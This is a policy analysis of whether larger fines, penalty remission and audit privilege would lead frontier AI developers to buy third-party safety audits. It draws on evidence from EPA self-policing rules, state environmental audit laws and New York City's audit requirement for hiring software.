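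### Testing and correcting are separate decisions

Pfaff and Sanchirico want the fine to give a firm reason to test whether it is causing harm, and then to correct any harm worth correcting. They argue that the usual legal remedies cannot do both, because the firm's own investigation leaves documents and witnesses that make the regulator more likely to discover the harm.

In one of their examples, the chance of detection is 30% for a firm that has investigated and 15% for a firm that has not. Suppose the harm is $10 million. Under strict liability, the regulator would have to set the fine at about $33.3 million, so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay $10 million (30% of the fine) if it leaves the harm alone. The firm will then correct the harm if doing so costs less than $10 million, which is what society would want.

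But a firm that never investigates expects to pay only $5 million in penalties. If correcting the problem would cost $7 million, society would gain $3 million from the correction, before the cost of the investigation. The firm would spend $7 million to avoid an expected penalty of $5 million, so it is better off not investigating, even though it would correct the problem if it knew about it.

Now suppose the correction would cost $12 million. It is not worth making, so a firm that investigated would leave the harm as it was. The investigation's only effect on the firm would be to double its expected penalty from $5 million to $10 million. Companies complain about this effect, but Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that public discussion had ignored the other effect, in which the firm undervalues a correction because it would probably have escaped the fine anyway.

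Raising the fine for everyone does not solve the problem. With a fine of $66.7 million, a firm that has not investigated expects to pay $10 million, so it will look for the harm that costs $7 million to correct. But a firm that has investigated expects to pay $20 million, so it would spend $12 million to correct a $10 million harm. The higher fine also increases the extra penalty a firm faces for having investigated.

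A negligence rule does somewhat better. It fines the firm only for failing to make a correction that was worth making, so the firm no longer pays a fine for leaving the $12 million problem uncorrected. The $7 million problem remains, because a firm that does not look for it still has only a 15% chance of being fined for it.

### Making the fine depend on the search

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose setting two fines for the same harm. In this example, a firm that had investigated would pay $33.3 million and a firm that had not would pay $66.7 million. Both would have an expected penalty of $10 million, so the only cost of investigating would be the investigation itself. The investigating firm would get the lower fine even if it had neither reported nor corrected the harm. That is a much broader concession than the policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires both reporting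 and correction.

In a 1997 draft of the article, Pfaff and Sanchirico answered the objection that a regulator often cannot tell whether a firm has investigated. They argued that the regulator can tell in the cases that matter, because if the firm's investigation helped the regulator discover the violation, the regulator must know that there was an investigation.

The published article develops this into a rule about documents. Suppose that the regulator has a revealing document in 70% of cases when it catches a firm that has investigated, but in only 20% of cases when it catches one that has not. It could charge one and a third times the harm when it has such a document, and eight times the harm when it does not. (The article prints "one-third", but the sum works only with one and a third.) The expected penalty would then equal the harm for both kinds of firm. This policy would be hard to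 defend in public, since a firm caught with an incriminating document would pay a sixth of what a firm caught without one would pay.

A discount for disclosure gives a firm that has investigated a reason to report what it found. If the regulator charges $66.7 million for a harm it discovers itself and $10 million for one the firm discloses, the firm will disclose, because keeping quiet has an expected cost of $20 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico worry that firms would confess to minor violations to distract the regulator from serious ones. They also doubt that the state would save as much on inspection as Kaplow and Shavell suggest, because it must stay ready to inspect and some firms will never investigate.

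The paper's last proposal adds a surcharge when the regulator finds a harm that the firm would have corrected if it had known about it. The surcharge penalizes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes offenders more severely if they knew about the harm. To apply it, the regulator needs to know roughly what each correction would have cost, which seems unrealistic for safeguards on a new AI model.

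Third-party audits of frontier developers remove part of this difficulty, because a state can easily find out whether a developer hired an auditor. It could fine an unaudited developer more for the same violation without guessing from documents. It would still not know how thorough the audit was. Pfaff and Sanchirico also assume that no cap prevents the regulator from setting the fine it wants. The Illinois cap does prevent this, and it is the same for audited and unaudited developers.

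### A condition for buying an audit

The trade-off fits into a small model. It is an original illustration that draws on these papers, not a published result. A developer has to decide whether to hire an auditor, and it cares only about expected costs:

- *q* is the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that it has committed a violation it does not know about.
- *p* is the chance that the regulator finds the violation without an audit.
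- *a* is the chance that the regulator learns of the violation through an audit.
- *F* is the fine for the violation.
- *m* is the share of the fine that the law remits after an audit, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- *c* is the cost of the audit in fees and staff time.
- *k* is the expected loss from exposing secrets to the auditor.
- *r* is the cost of correcting the violation.

Without an audit, the developer expects to pay *qpF* in fines. With an audit, it expects to pay *qa*(1 − *m*)*F* in fines, plus the cost of the audit, the expected loss of secrets and *qr* for corrections. It buys the audit if the saving in fines exceeds the other costs:

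*qF*[*p* − *a*(1 − *m*)] > *c* + *k* + *qr*

The fine appears only on the left. Each extra dollar of fine changes the developer's gain from an audit by *q* times the expression in brackets, so a higher fine raises demand only if *p* is greater than *a*(1 − *m*). If *p* is smaller, a higher fine makes the developer less willing to hire an auditor.

Rearranging this shows that the share of the fine remitted, *m*, must be greater than 1 − *p*/*a*. If the audit always exposes the violation (*a* = 1) and the regulator would otherwise find it 10% of the time, the law must remit more than 90% of the fine. This is Kaplow and Shavell's discount for a violator who already knows what it did. An unaudited developer needs a larger discount because it must also pay for the audit.

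Whether a higher fine makes a firm buy an audit depends a lot on whether correcting a lapse removes the liability. If an auditor finds before a release that the developer has skipped a required test, the developer can run the test and no violation occurs. In the model, *a* is then zero, and a higher fine always makes the audit more attractive. If the auditor finds the same lapse a year after the release, the developer can run the test late but cannot undo the violation. An annual audit like the one in Illinois will find both kinds of lapse. Its report on any material deviation goes to the Attorney General, so *a* could be close to one for violations that have already occurred.

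Audit privilege reduces *a*, while penalty remission raises *m*. If remission is complete, *a* drops out of the condition, so privilege has no additional effect in the model. In practice, privilege could still protect the developer from private lawsuits.

*Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen 2000) has the closest published model. In it, a firm can audit itself, correct what it finds and report it, or do none of these. Without inspections, even a very large fine does not make the firm audit. With some inspections, the regulator gets audits at the lowest cost by waiving the whole fine for a firm that audits, corrects and reports, and charging the maximum fine to a firm that does not audit. An audit can also make inspectors better at finding violations, but this does not change the outcome because the regulator always prefers to reward the firm for reporting.

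Friesen also describes a model by Mishra, Newman and Stinson (1997) in which, contrary to the companies' complaint, firms audit more when the regulator has a right to read their audit reports. But the model assumes that inspections never miss a violation, which leaves much less for an audit report to reveal. Inspectors of a frontier developer would surely miss many violations, so the Coors problem seems more relevant.

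### A worked example

In an invented example, the developer puts the chance of a hidden violation at 30% and the regulator's chance of finding it unaided at 10%, while an audit would certainly expose it. The audit costs $2 million, the expected loss from exposed secrets is $5 million and a correction costs $2 million. The costs on the right of the condition total $7.6 million, including an expected $0.6 million for corrections (30% of $2 million).

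The two fines in the table are real maximums for a repeated violation in Illinois ($3 million) and for a company with $20 billion in turnover under the EU AI Act ($600 million). Neither law offers full remission. The last column adds a $3 million fine that the regulator is certain to impose on a firm without an audit.

| Fine for the violation | Share remitted | Saving in expected fines | Gain from an audit | Gain with a $3 million fine for no audit |
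|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | None | −$0.81 million | −$8.41 million | −$5.41 million |
| $3 million | All | $0.09 million | −$7.51 million | −$4.51 million |
| $600 million | None | −$162 million | −$169.6 million | −$166.6 million |
| $600 million | All | $18 million | $10.4 million | $13.4 million |

The developer buys an audit only when the fine is $600 million and the law remits all of it. Without remission, raising the fine from $3 million to $600 million makes the audit about $161 million less attractive. That figure depends on the extreme assumption that an audit raises the regulator's chance of learning about the violation from 10% to 100%. If an audit raised that chance by less, the higher fine would still make the audit less attractive, but by a smaller amount.

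Remission hardly matters at the lower fine, because even if the regulator were certain to find the violation without an audit, the expected penalty would be only $0.9 million, while the audit and any correction would cost $7.6 million. At the higher fine with full remission, the audit is worthwhile for the firm if the regulator would find at least about 4.2% of violations unaided. If the regulator would find 10%, the fine has to be above about $253 million to make the audit worthwhile.

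If the fine is $600 million, the developer buys the audit only if the law waives more than about 94% of it. The EPA's policy waives the whole punitive part of a fine when a firm finds a violation through a systematic audit, then discloses and corrects it. If the firm finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the policy waives 75% of that part. In this example, a 75% discount would leave the developer $34.6 million worse off with an audit than without one.

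Remission also changes which developers want an audit. With the $600 million fine and no remission, the audit's value to a developer falls by $5.4 million for each percentage point increase in the developer's estimate of the chance that it broke the rules. The developers most likely to have broken the rules are therefore the least willing to buy an audit. With full remission, a developer buys the audit if it thinks the chance of a violation is above about 12%, and declines otherwise. A regulator would much prefer that the developers buying audits be the ones that suspect a violation.

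### The price of full remission

A developer that knows it will be audited and forgiven the whole fine can skip a safety test, wait for the auditor to notice, and pay only for the correction. Pfaff and Sanchirico report that Dana (1996) opposed immunity for audited firms because it would weaken their incentive to prevent violations. Friesen's model holds firms' precautions fixed, and she accepts that complete remission may no longer be the best policy if firms can change them.

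Pfaff and Sanchirico propose raising the fine for firms that do not investigate. In the worked example, if an audited developer pays the full $3 million for a violation, an unaudited developer would have to be fined $30 million for the two expected penalties to be equal. That would stop the fine from discouraging the audit, but it would not cover the audit's cost. To cover that cost as well, the fine for the unaudited developer would have to exceed about $283 million, almost a hundred times the Illinois cap.

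### Adding a fine for having no audit

If the law also imposes a fine *G* for having no audit, and the regulator detects a missing audit with probability *s*, the condition becomes:

*qF*[*p* − *a*(1 − *m*)] + *sG* > *c* + *k* + *qr*

Raising *G* increases demand as long as *s* is above zero, and *s* could be close to one because a missing audit is easy to notice.

In the example, though, a $3 million fine that is certain to be imposed changes none of the four decisions. The Illinois act is closest to the first row, with a $3 million fine for the violation and no guaranteed remission. In that row, the developer is still $5.41 million better off without an audit. Eliminating its expected loss from exposed secrets would save it $5 million, so it still wouldn't buy the audit. If the law also remitted the fine for the violation, the developer would buy the audit once that expected loss fell below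 $0.49 million.

The Illinois cap covers both kinds of fine, so raising it would increase both. A higher fine for the missing audit would increase demand for audits, while a higher fine for the violation would reduce it. With these numbers, each extra dollar on the cap increases the audit's net benefit to the developer by 73 cents, and the developer buys the audit once the cap is above about $10.4 million. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum fines on either side of that figure, $10 million and $30 million, but it no longer required an audit.

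A high *F* can also outweigh *G*. With a $600 million fine for the violation and no remission, the developer would not comply until the fine for a missing audit reached almost $170 million.

### What the calculation leaves out

Reputation is probably the largest omission. In the case nearest to Illinois, goodwill from customers and insurers would make a developer comply if it were worth more than $5.41 million a year. That is about 1.1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and less than 0.03% for one with $20 billion. The threat of losing a few contracts would be enough to make a large developer comply. But a bad audit can also damage a developer's reputation, and redactions may not hide the bad result.

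A court can also order a developer to hire an auditor. The developer can then no longer treat the fine as the price of going without an audit, because defying the order brings further sanctions. Such an order makes the size of *G* almost irrelevant.

The calculation covers a single year. A developer that refuses an audit every year pays the fine each time but also saves the cost of the audit, so repetition alone does not change the comparison. Repetition matters more for a continuing violation, because correcting it once, at a cost of $2 million, could remove the risk of a fine in every later year. If the chance of a fine is 10% each year, the correction would take nearly seven years to pay for itself with a $3 million fine and less than two weeks with a $600 million fine.

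In practice, auditors miss some violations. Without remission, a developer facing a $600 million fine would expect to pay $81 million less with a careless auditor, who overlooks half of all violations, than with a thorough one, who finds them all. The higher fine therefore strengthens the developer's preference for a careless auditor. With full remission, the developer prefers the thorough auditor, gaining $10.4 million from that audit and only $1.7 million from the careless one, because violations that the auditor misses can still incur the full fine.

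Competition could raise or lower the demand for audits. Buying an audit puts a developer at less of a cost disadvantage if every rival has to buy one too, but the developer may still fear that its secrets will reach them. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, criticise earlier models for assuming large numbers of small firms. They find that a discount for self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how concentrated the market is and whether inspecting a large firm costs the regulator more than inspecting a small one. Only a few companies build frontier models, and inspecting the largest of them presumably costs more, but nobody knows by how much.

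## Evidence from environmental regulation

American environmental law offers the longest record of companies deciding whether to search for their own violations under threat of fines. In the 1990s the federal government and most states began to reward companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Researchers have since studied which companies reported violations, what they reported and whether pollution fell. They have learned a fair amount about the effects of inspections and of reduced penalties for self-reporting, but almost nothing about the effect of larger fines.

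### What the EPA forgives

The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One part takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not treating its waste. The rest, the "gravity" component, is punishment. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually called the Audit Policy, the agency waives the whole gravity component if the company meets nine conditions:

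1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a documented compliance programme.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the check that revealed it.
3. The company told the EPA in writing within 10 days.
4. It did so before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower's report, and before the agency was about to find out anyway.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days and repaired any harm.
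6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The facility had not committed the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation was not part of a pattern at the parent company over the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated with the agency, including by handing over documents.

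A company that meets every condition except the first receives a 75% penalty reduction. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) later extended the disclosure deadline to 21 days.

The agency still normally collects the other part of the fine, because otherwise a company could profit by complying late. The policy is only guidance for settlements, so companies have no enforceable right to the discount. In practice the EPA seems to have been generous. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, obtained penalty data for 70% of the disclosures made from 2001 to 2005, and 97% of those ended with no penalty.

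The second condition is a problem for anyone who wants to attach penalty remission to an audit mandate. The EPA wanted to reward effort that the law did not require, so a violation found by a compulsory audit earns no discount. If Illinois copied the policy word for word, a frontier developer would get no discount for a lapse that its annual audit uncovered. The eighth condition might also exclude the most important lapses, such as releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

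### State privilege and immunity laws

Many companies thought the federal offer was too small, and state legislatures were more sympathetic. Oregon enacted the first audit privilege in 1993. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counted 26 states that had adopted privilege, complete immunity or both, and another 17 that offered only a limited discount like the EPA's. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reproduces an EPA list from August 2001 that includes Illinois among the states with a privilege for environmental audits. Audit privilege was therefore not new to Illinois when it passed its AI act without one.

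Privilege kept the audit report out of administrative, civil and sometimes criminal proceedings. A company usually lost the privilege if it failed to correct the violation diligently, and the privilege did not cover documents that the law already required. Immunity removed the penalty for violations that the company reported. Most immunity laws required the company to cooperate only in investigating the disclosed violation, whereas the EPA could demand the relevant part of the audit report and access to the people who had done the audit.

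The EPA opposed audit privilege and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that granted too much of it. It argued that secrecy would weaken public trust, that companies would label almost any awkward evidence "audit" material, and that courts would have to hold small trials to decide what the privilege covered.

It also argued that companies did not need privilege, citing a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. More than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. The few large and mid-sized companies that did not audit mostly saw no need to, and concern about confidentiality was among their least important reasons. More than half of respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties.

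That last answer is weak evidence, since any company would like lower penalties. The answer on confidentiality is more interesting because companies were lobbying for privilege at the time and had good reason to exaggerate the problem. But they mainly worried that a regulator or an opponent in court would use the findings against them. A frontier developer also worries that an outsider will learn how to build its model.

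### What companies confessed to

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented these figures as proof that the policy worked. To check what the violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico coded the agency's paper files on 137 audit cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and compared those violations with ones the EPA had found by its ordinary methods.

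Reporting or record-keeping violations made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations, compared with 17% of those the agency found itself. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 per self-disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases. Self-disclosed violations also had a lower average fine than administrative ones under every environmental law except the Clean Air Act, which had only four self-disclosed violations. The difference therefore wasn't simply that the disclosing companies had broken laws that carry lower fines.

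The extreme case is the telephone company GTE, which accounted for 511 of the 600 disclosed violations that an EPA newsletter highlighted in 1998. All 511 were failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Pfaff and Sanchirico rejected the easy explanation that the discount was too small, because a small discount would not by itself attract minor violations in particular. They suggested looking at which part of the fine the EPA waives. For a company that already knows about a violation, the gravity share of the fine is the discount for confessing, and by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning it has to exceed the chance of escaping detection:

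*x* > 1 − *p*

Here *x* is the gravity share and *p* is the chance that the EPA finds the violation on its own. GTE's gravity component was $2.38 million and its gain from the violation was $52,264, so *x* was almost 98%. GTE could have expected to save money by confessing if it put the EPA's chance of discovering the batteries at more than about 2.1%. For a factory whose gain made up half of its fine, that chance would have to be above 50% for confessing to save money.

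The total fine does not appear in the formula, so doubling both parts of GTE's fine would have doubled the amount at stake without changing the decision. This is true only for a company that knows what it did. The total still matters to a company deciding whether to pay for an audit.

The explanation fits the few cases with enough data. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the size of the company's gain in seven cases besides GTE's, and in five of them it was 2% or less of the fine. But they had no such data on violations that companies chose not to disclose, so they could not test the explanation properly. Missing forms may also be cheaper to find than leaks. And disclosing a leak may give a company's neighbours grounds to sue, which a corrected paperwork violation generally does not.

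Stafford's figures show that the programme was still small in 2005. Of the about 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated, about 1,500, or roughly one in 700, disclosed a violation that year, while the agency inspected or evaluated 21,000.

### Inspections and threats

*Turning Themselves In*, an earlier version of an article Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published in 2008, uses a comprehensive dataset on the EPA's Audit Policy to examine which facilities disclosed their violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Short and Toffel found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure and none that audit privilege did.

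The aftermath of the GTE case fits this pattern. Ten other telecommunications companies presumably realised that the EPA now knew to ask about batteries, and they soon reached agreements with the agency over 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities. Most of the violations were again failures to report.

The correlation between inspections and disclosure probably overstates the effect of inspections. Inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those facilities have more to disclose. Companies also learn from inspections which rules they have overlooked. Still, the EPA did not reduce penalties for violations found after an inspection had begun, so these facilities were not merely disclosing violations that an inspector was about to record.

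*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied whether companies that had committed to police themselves followed through, using data on hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. According to a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, surveillance of these facilities increased compliance while overt threats decreased it. But the magazine's explanation supports only a weaker claim about threats. It says that companies that began to regulate themselves only when the EPA said it would punish them "did not improve compliance outcomes", which does not mean that their compliance got worse.

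Short also told the magazine that imposing audits on companies as part of a settlement does not help. This is discouraging, because these settlements are the closest thing in this literature to an audit mandate. But the EPA presumably threatened companies with bad records more often, and Short and Toffel found that companies with a history of poor compliance were less likely to keep their commitments. Some of the apparent effect of threats may therefore be due to differences between the companies. An outside auditor might also do better than a reluctant company checking itself.

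The results were better for companies that came forward voluntarily. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that these companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement resources away from them. A 2008 version of the paper found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with more problematic histories. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny of every company that comes forward would therefore be trusting some that have not changed.

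### Privilege, immunity and pollution

Guerrero and Innes measured pollution directly rather than studying who disclosed. Using 22,408 observations, they compared toxic releases from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, as different states adopted different laws. Their method accounted for lasting differences between each state's industries and for changes over time that affected all of them.

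In the simpler model, privilege reduced emissions by about 15.7% of the sample average, while complete immunity raised them by 11.7%. In a model that allowed for last year's emissions, the long-run reduction was 8.1% and the long-run increase was 4.5%. Limited discounts like the EPA's also seemed to reduce emissions, most clearly in states that offered them only to small businesses, where the estimated reduction was between 8.7% and 11%. Government inspections became less frequent under privilege and limited discounts, and more frequent under complete immunity.

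Guerrero and Innes think that immunity backfired because companies had less to fear from a violation and took less care to prevent one. But almost every state with immunity also had privilege. Adding the two estimates suggests that a state with both laws had emissions about 4% lower than it would have had with neither, so immunity cancelled most of the benefit of privilege.

The estimates are large for laws about evidence and penalties, and there are reasons to be cautious. States chose their own laws, perhaps when their industries were changing anyway. The emissions figures come from companies' own reports, and about 13% of the violations in Pfaff and Sanchirico's audit cases were failures to submit those reports, so better auditing could have increased recorded pollution.

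Other evidence on compliance is mixed. Stafford says her 2005 study of hazardous waste rules found no significant effect of the federal policy on compliance, although the state laws may have reduced violations.

### Discounts in the laboratory

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, avoided the problem of who chooses which law by paying 180 students to play the firm. Each student chose the probability of an accident, between 5% and 95%, and earned less for choosing a safer option. In the basic version, the student had a 60% chance of being inspected and paid $2.50 if the inspection revealed an accident, so the expected penalty for an accident was $1.50.

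In the other versions, students could commit in advance to disclosing any accident in return for a smaller but certain fine. Sometimes they learned for free whether an accident had happened, and sometimes they had to pay 20 cents to find out, a fee that represents the cost of an audit. The table gives the expected numbers for all 180 students, estimated from their choices.

| Version | Accidents | Accidents disclosed | Inspections needed |
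|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to disclose | 92 | None | 108 |
| $2.35 fine if disclosed | 83 | 18 | 96 |
| $1.50 fine if disclosed | 91 | 43 | 82 |
| $0.97 fine if disclosed | 112 | 80 | 61 |
| $0.97 fine if disclosed, 20 cents to find out | 99 | About 60 | 73 |

When the disclosure fine was $1.50, equal to the expected penalty, students disclosed many accidents and took as much care as before. Kaplow and Shavell predicted this for violators who know what they have done. Cutting the fine to $0.97 led to far more disclosures, but students also took less care and had 22% more accidents than in the basic version.

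Charging 20 cents for the information reduced the number of disclosed accidents from 80 to about 60 at the same $0.97 fine, but there were about 7% more accidents than in the basic version. In this experiment, the larger discount needed to make a search worthwhile somewhat reduced care.

The experiment leaves out the problem Coors had. A student who paid to find out about an accident created no documents or witnesses, so the search did not make an inspector more likely to discover the accident.

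### The size of the fine and the chance of inspection

None of these studies compares similar firms that committed similar violations but faced different fines. Federal fines vary mostly because the violations differ, which is why Pfaff and Sanchirico could use them as a measure of seriousness. The state immunity laws changed the share of the fine that a company escaped. Murphy and Stranlund kept the ordinary fine at $2.50 and the chance of inspection at 60%, and varied only the discount and the cost of discovering violations.

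The chance of inspection varied, so Short and Toffel could compare facilities that the government had recently inspected with those it had not. Their results on enforcement actions are harder to interpret, because a company that has just faced one may expect to be caught more easily next time, to be fined more heavily, or both.

Inspections and fines both raise the expected penalty, but they can have opposite effects on whether a firm buys an audit. More inspections make going without an audit riskier and so increase demand, while a higher fine can reduce demand if the law remits too little of it. Evidence about inspections is a reasonably good guide to the effect of fines when a firm already knows about its violation and has no way to report it. The finding that inspected facilities come forward is therefore a reason to hire inspectors, but it gives little reason to expect the same result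 from raising the cap in Illinois.

### Audits that no regulator hears about

The EPA defines an environmental audit as a review "by regulated entities" of their own operations. Most of the audits behind these studies were internal, so a company could choose who saw its confidential information. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did study outside auditors, but it tested whether they reported honestly, and the plants there had to be audited anyway.

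The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of the number of audits. A company can audit itself, correct what it finds and tell nobody. It can also find a violation without an audit, disclose it and still claim the 75% discount. Pfaff and Sanchirico thought it possible, perhaps likely, that many audits were never reported to the EPA, and nobody knows how many there were.

This may explain why privilege appears to have no effect in one study and a large effect in another. Privilege protects a company that audits itself and doesn't disclose what it finds, so it could lead to more audits and less pollution without any more disclosures. That would fit the results in Guerrero and Innes and in Short and Toffel. Immunity rewards only companies that report, so it could produce more disclosures while making companies less careful. If that is right, a regulator that judged the two laws by the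 number of disclosures would prefer immunity, even though it is the worse law.

### From a million facilities to a handful of developers

The EPA regulated about 1.1 million facilities in 2005 and inspected or evaluated about 2% of them. A state with a handful of frontier developers could examine every one each year if it could find enough specialists. Environmental agencies needed facilities to police themselves because they could not inspect them all, so that argument for forgiving fines is weaker for AI. A promise of fewer inspections in return for disclosure would also be worth little to a developer that the public and several governments were already watching.

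The small number of companies also makes a law's effect harder to measure. Guerrero and Innes could compare thousands of combinations of industry, state and year. Even several rounds of audits in Illinois will produce perhaps a few dozen reports, from companies that differ in many ways.

Companies find it harder to disclose violations when standards are unsettled. GTE could check whether it had filed a form about a battery, but a developer may not know whether its tests for biological risk were thorough enough to satisfy its own framework. An EPA-style deadline starts when the company learns that a violation "may have occurred", which could be before the developer knows whether one did. Companies in the environmental cases mostly disclosed breaches of rules that were easy to check, so developers offered a similar penalty reduction would probably begin with late transparency reports and missing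 summaries, which matter less than whether the safeguards work.

The EPA's method of splitting a fine into the violator's gain and a punitive part would also be difficult to apply to AI developers. The agency can estimate what a factory saved by not treating its waste. The gain from skipping a safety test is harder to estimate, because it may be a few weeks' lead over a rival, which could be worth a great deal or nothing. Suppose the lead is worth $10 million and the punitive part of the fine is $1 million. If the regulator waived only the punitive part for developers that confess, a developer would expect to save money by confessing only if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 91%. If the regulator waived the gain too, the developer could profit from skipping the test.

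Environmental regulators could use data on toxic releases, though flawed, to look for the effects of their policies. Frontier AI has no comparable measure of harm, and the catastrophes that the Illinois act is meant to prevent may not happen for years whether or not developers are careful. If a legislature gave AI audits the privilege that some states gave environmental audits, it would have no easy way to tell whether the models had become safer.

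## Evidence from AI and platform audit laws already in force

Two existing laws come closer to a frontier audit mandate than anything in environmental law, because they require companies to hire outside auditors to examine their software. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring tools since July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 a day. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Few employers in New York appear to have published an audit, while nearly every platform in Europe has. The laws differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that the larger fine explains the gap.

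### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The audit consists of calculating how often the software favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then dividing each group's rate by that of the most favoured group. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply.

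An employer needs an audit if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview can say that the law does not apply, even if another employer using identical software needs an audit.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The students searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

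That looks like mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues decline to call it that. They coined the term "null compliance" for a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or the firm is simply outside its scope. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- the employer does not use such a tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not apply to its tool;
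- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and has chosen not to publish it;
- it sends the notice to applicants by email or post;
- it has published the documents where they are hard to find.

Outsiders cannot tell from an employer's website whether the employer has no tool, which is legal, or is illegally hiding a bad audit.

It is not known how many of the 267 employers needed an audit. If one in ten used a covered tool, about half of those complied, but if half used one, only about a tenth of those did. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but employers that knew they were breaking the law had little reason to reply. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit.

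The sample over-represents employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first months, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

### When publishing costs more than the fine

The fine ranges from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. The law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation, so the maximum could be higher.

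An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives applicants and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) evidence for a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues argue that such claims can cost much more than the city's fine. One settlement they cite was smaller than the maximum fine. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an EEOC suit over a system that automatically screened out older applicants. But the argument holds even if lawsuits cost less than the maximum fine, as long as publishing a bad audit is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than hiding one is to lead to a fine.

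Suppose an employer with a bad audit believes the city is 1% likely to impose the full $547,500 fine if it doesn't publish, and that publishing would raise the chance of a $365,000 settlement by five percentage points. The expected cost is $5,475 for withholding the audit and $18,250 for publishing it. With these invented probabilities, the employer can expect to save money by withholding the audit unless the city more than triples the fine or raises the chance of imposing it above about 3.3%.

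The published audits fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, if not most, tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason.

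Wright and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves employers hid bad results. But if the auditors are right, some employers were willing to buy an audit but not to publish it. Counting published audits would then understate demand for audits, much as counting disclosures to the EPA does.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, to find gaps before they create legal liability.

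### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. This was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

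The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. This suggests that an agency without specialists can miss many problems even when it has the documents. The department had not consulted the technical experts available in another city office.

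The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The 17 potential violations were therefore at companies that had at least tried to comply, or wanted to appear to. They can't be used to estimate how many employers should have had an audit and did not.

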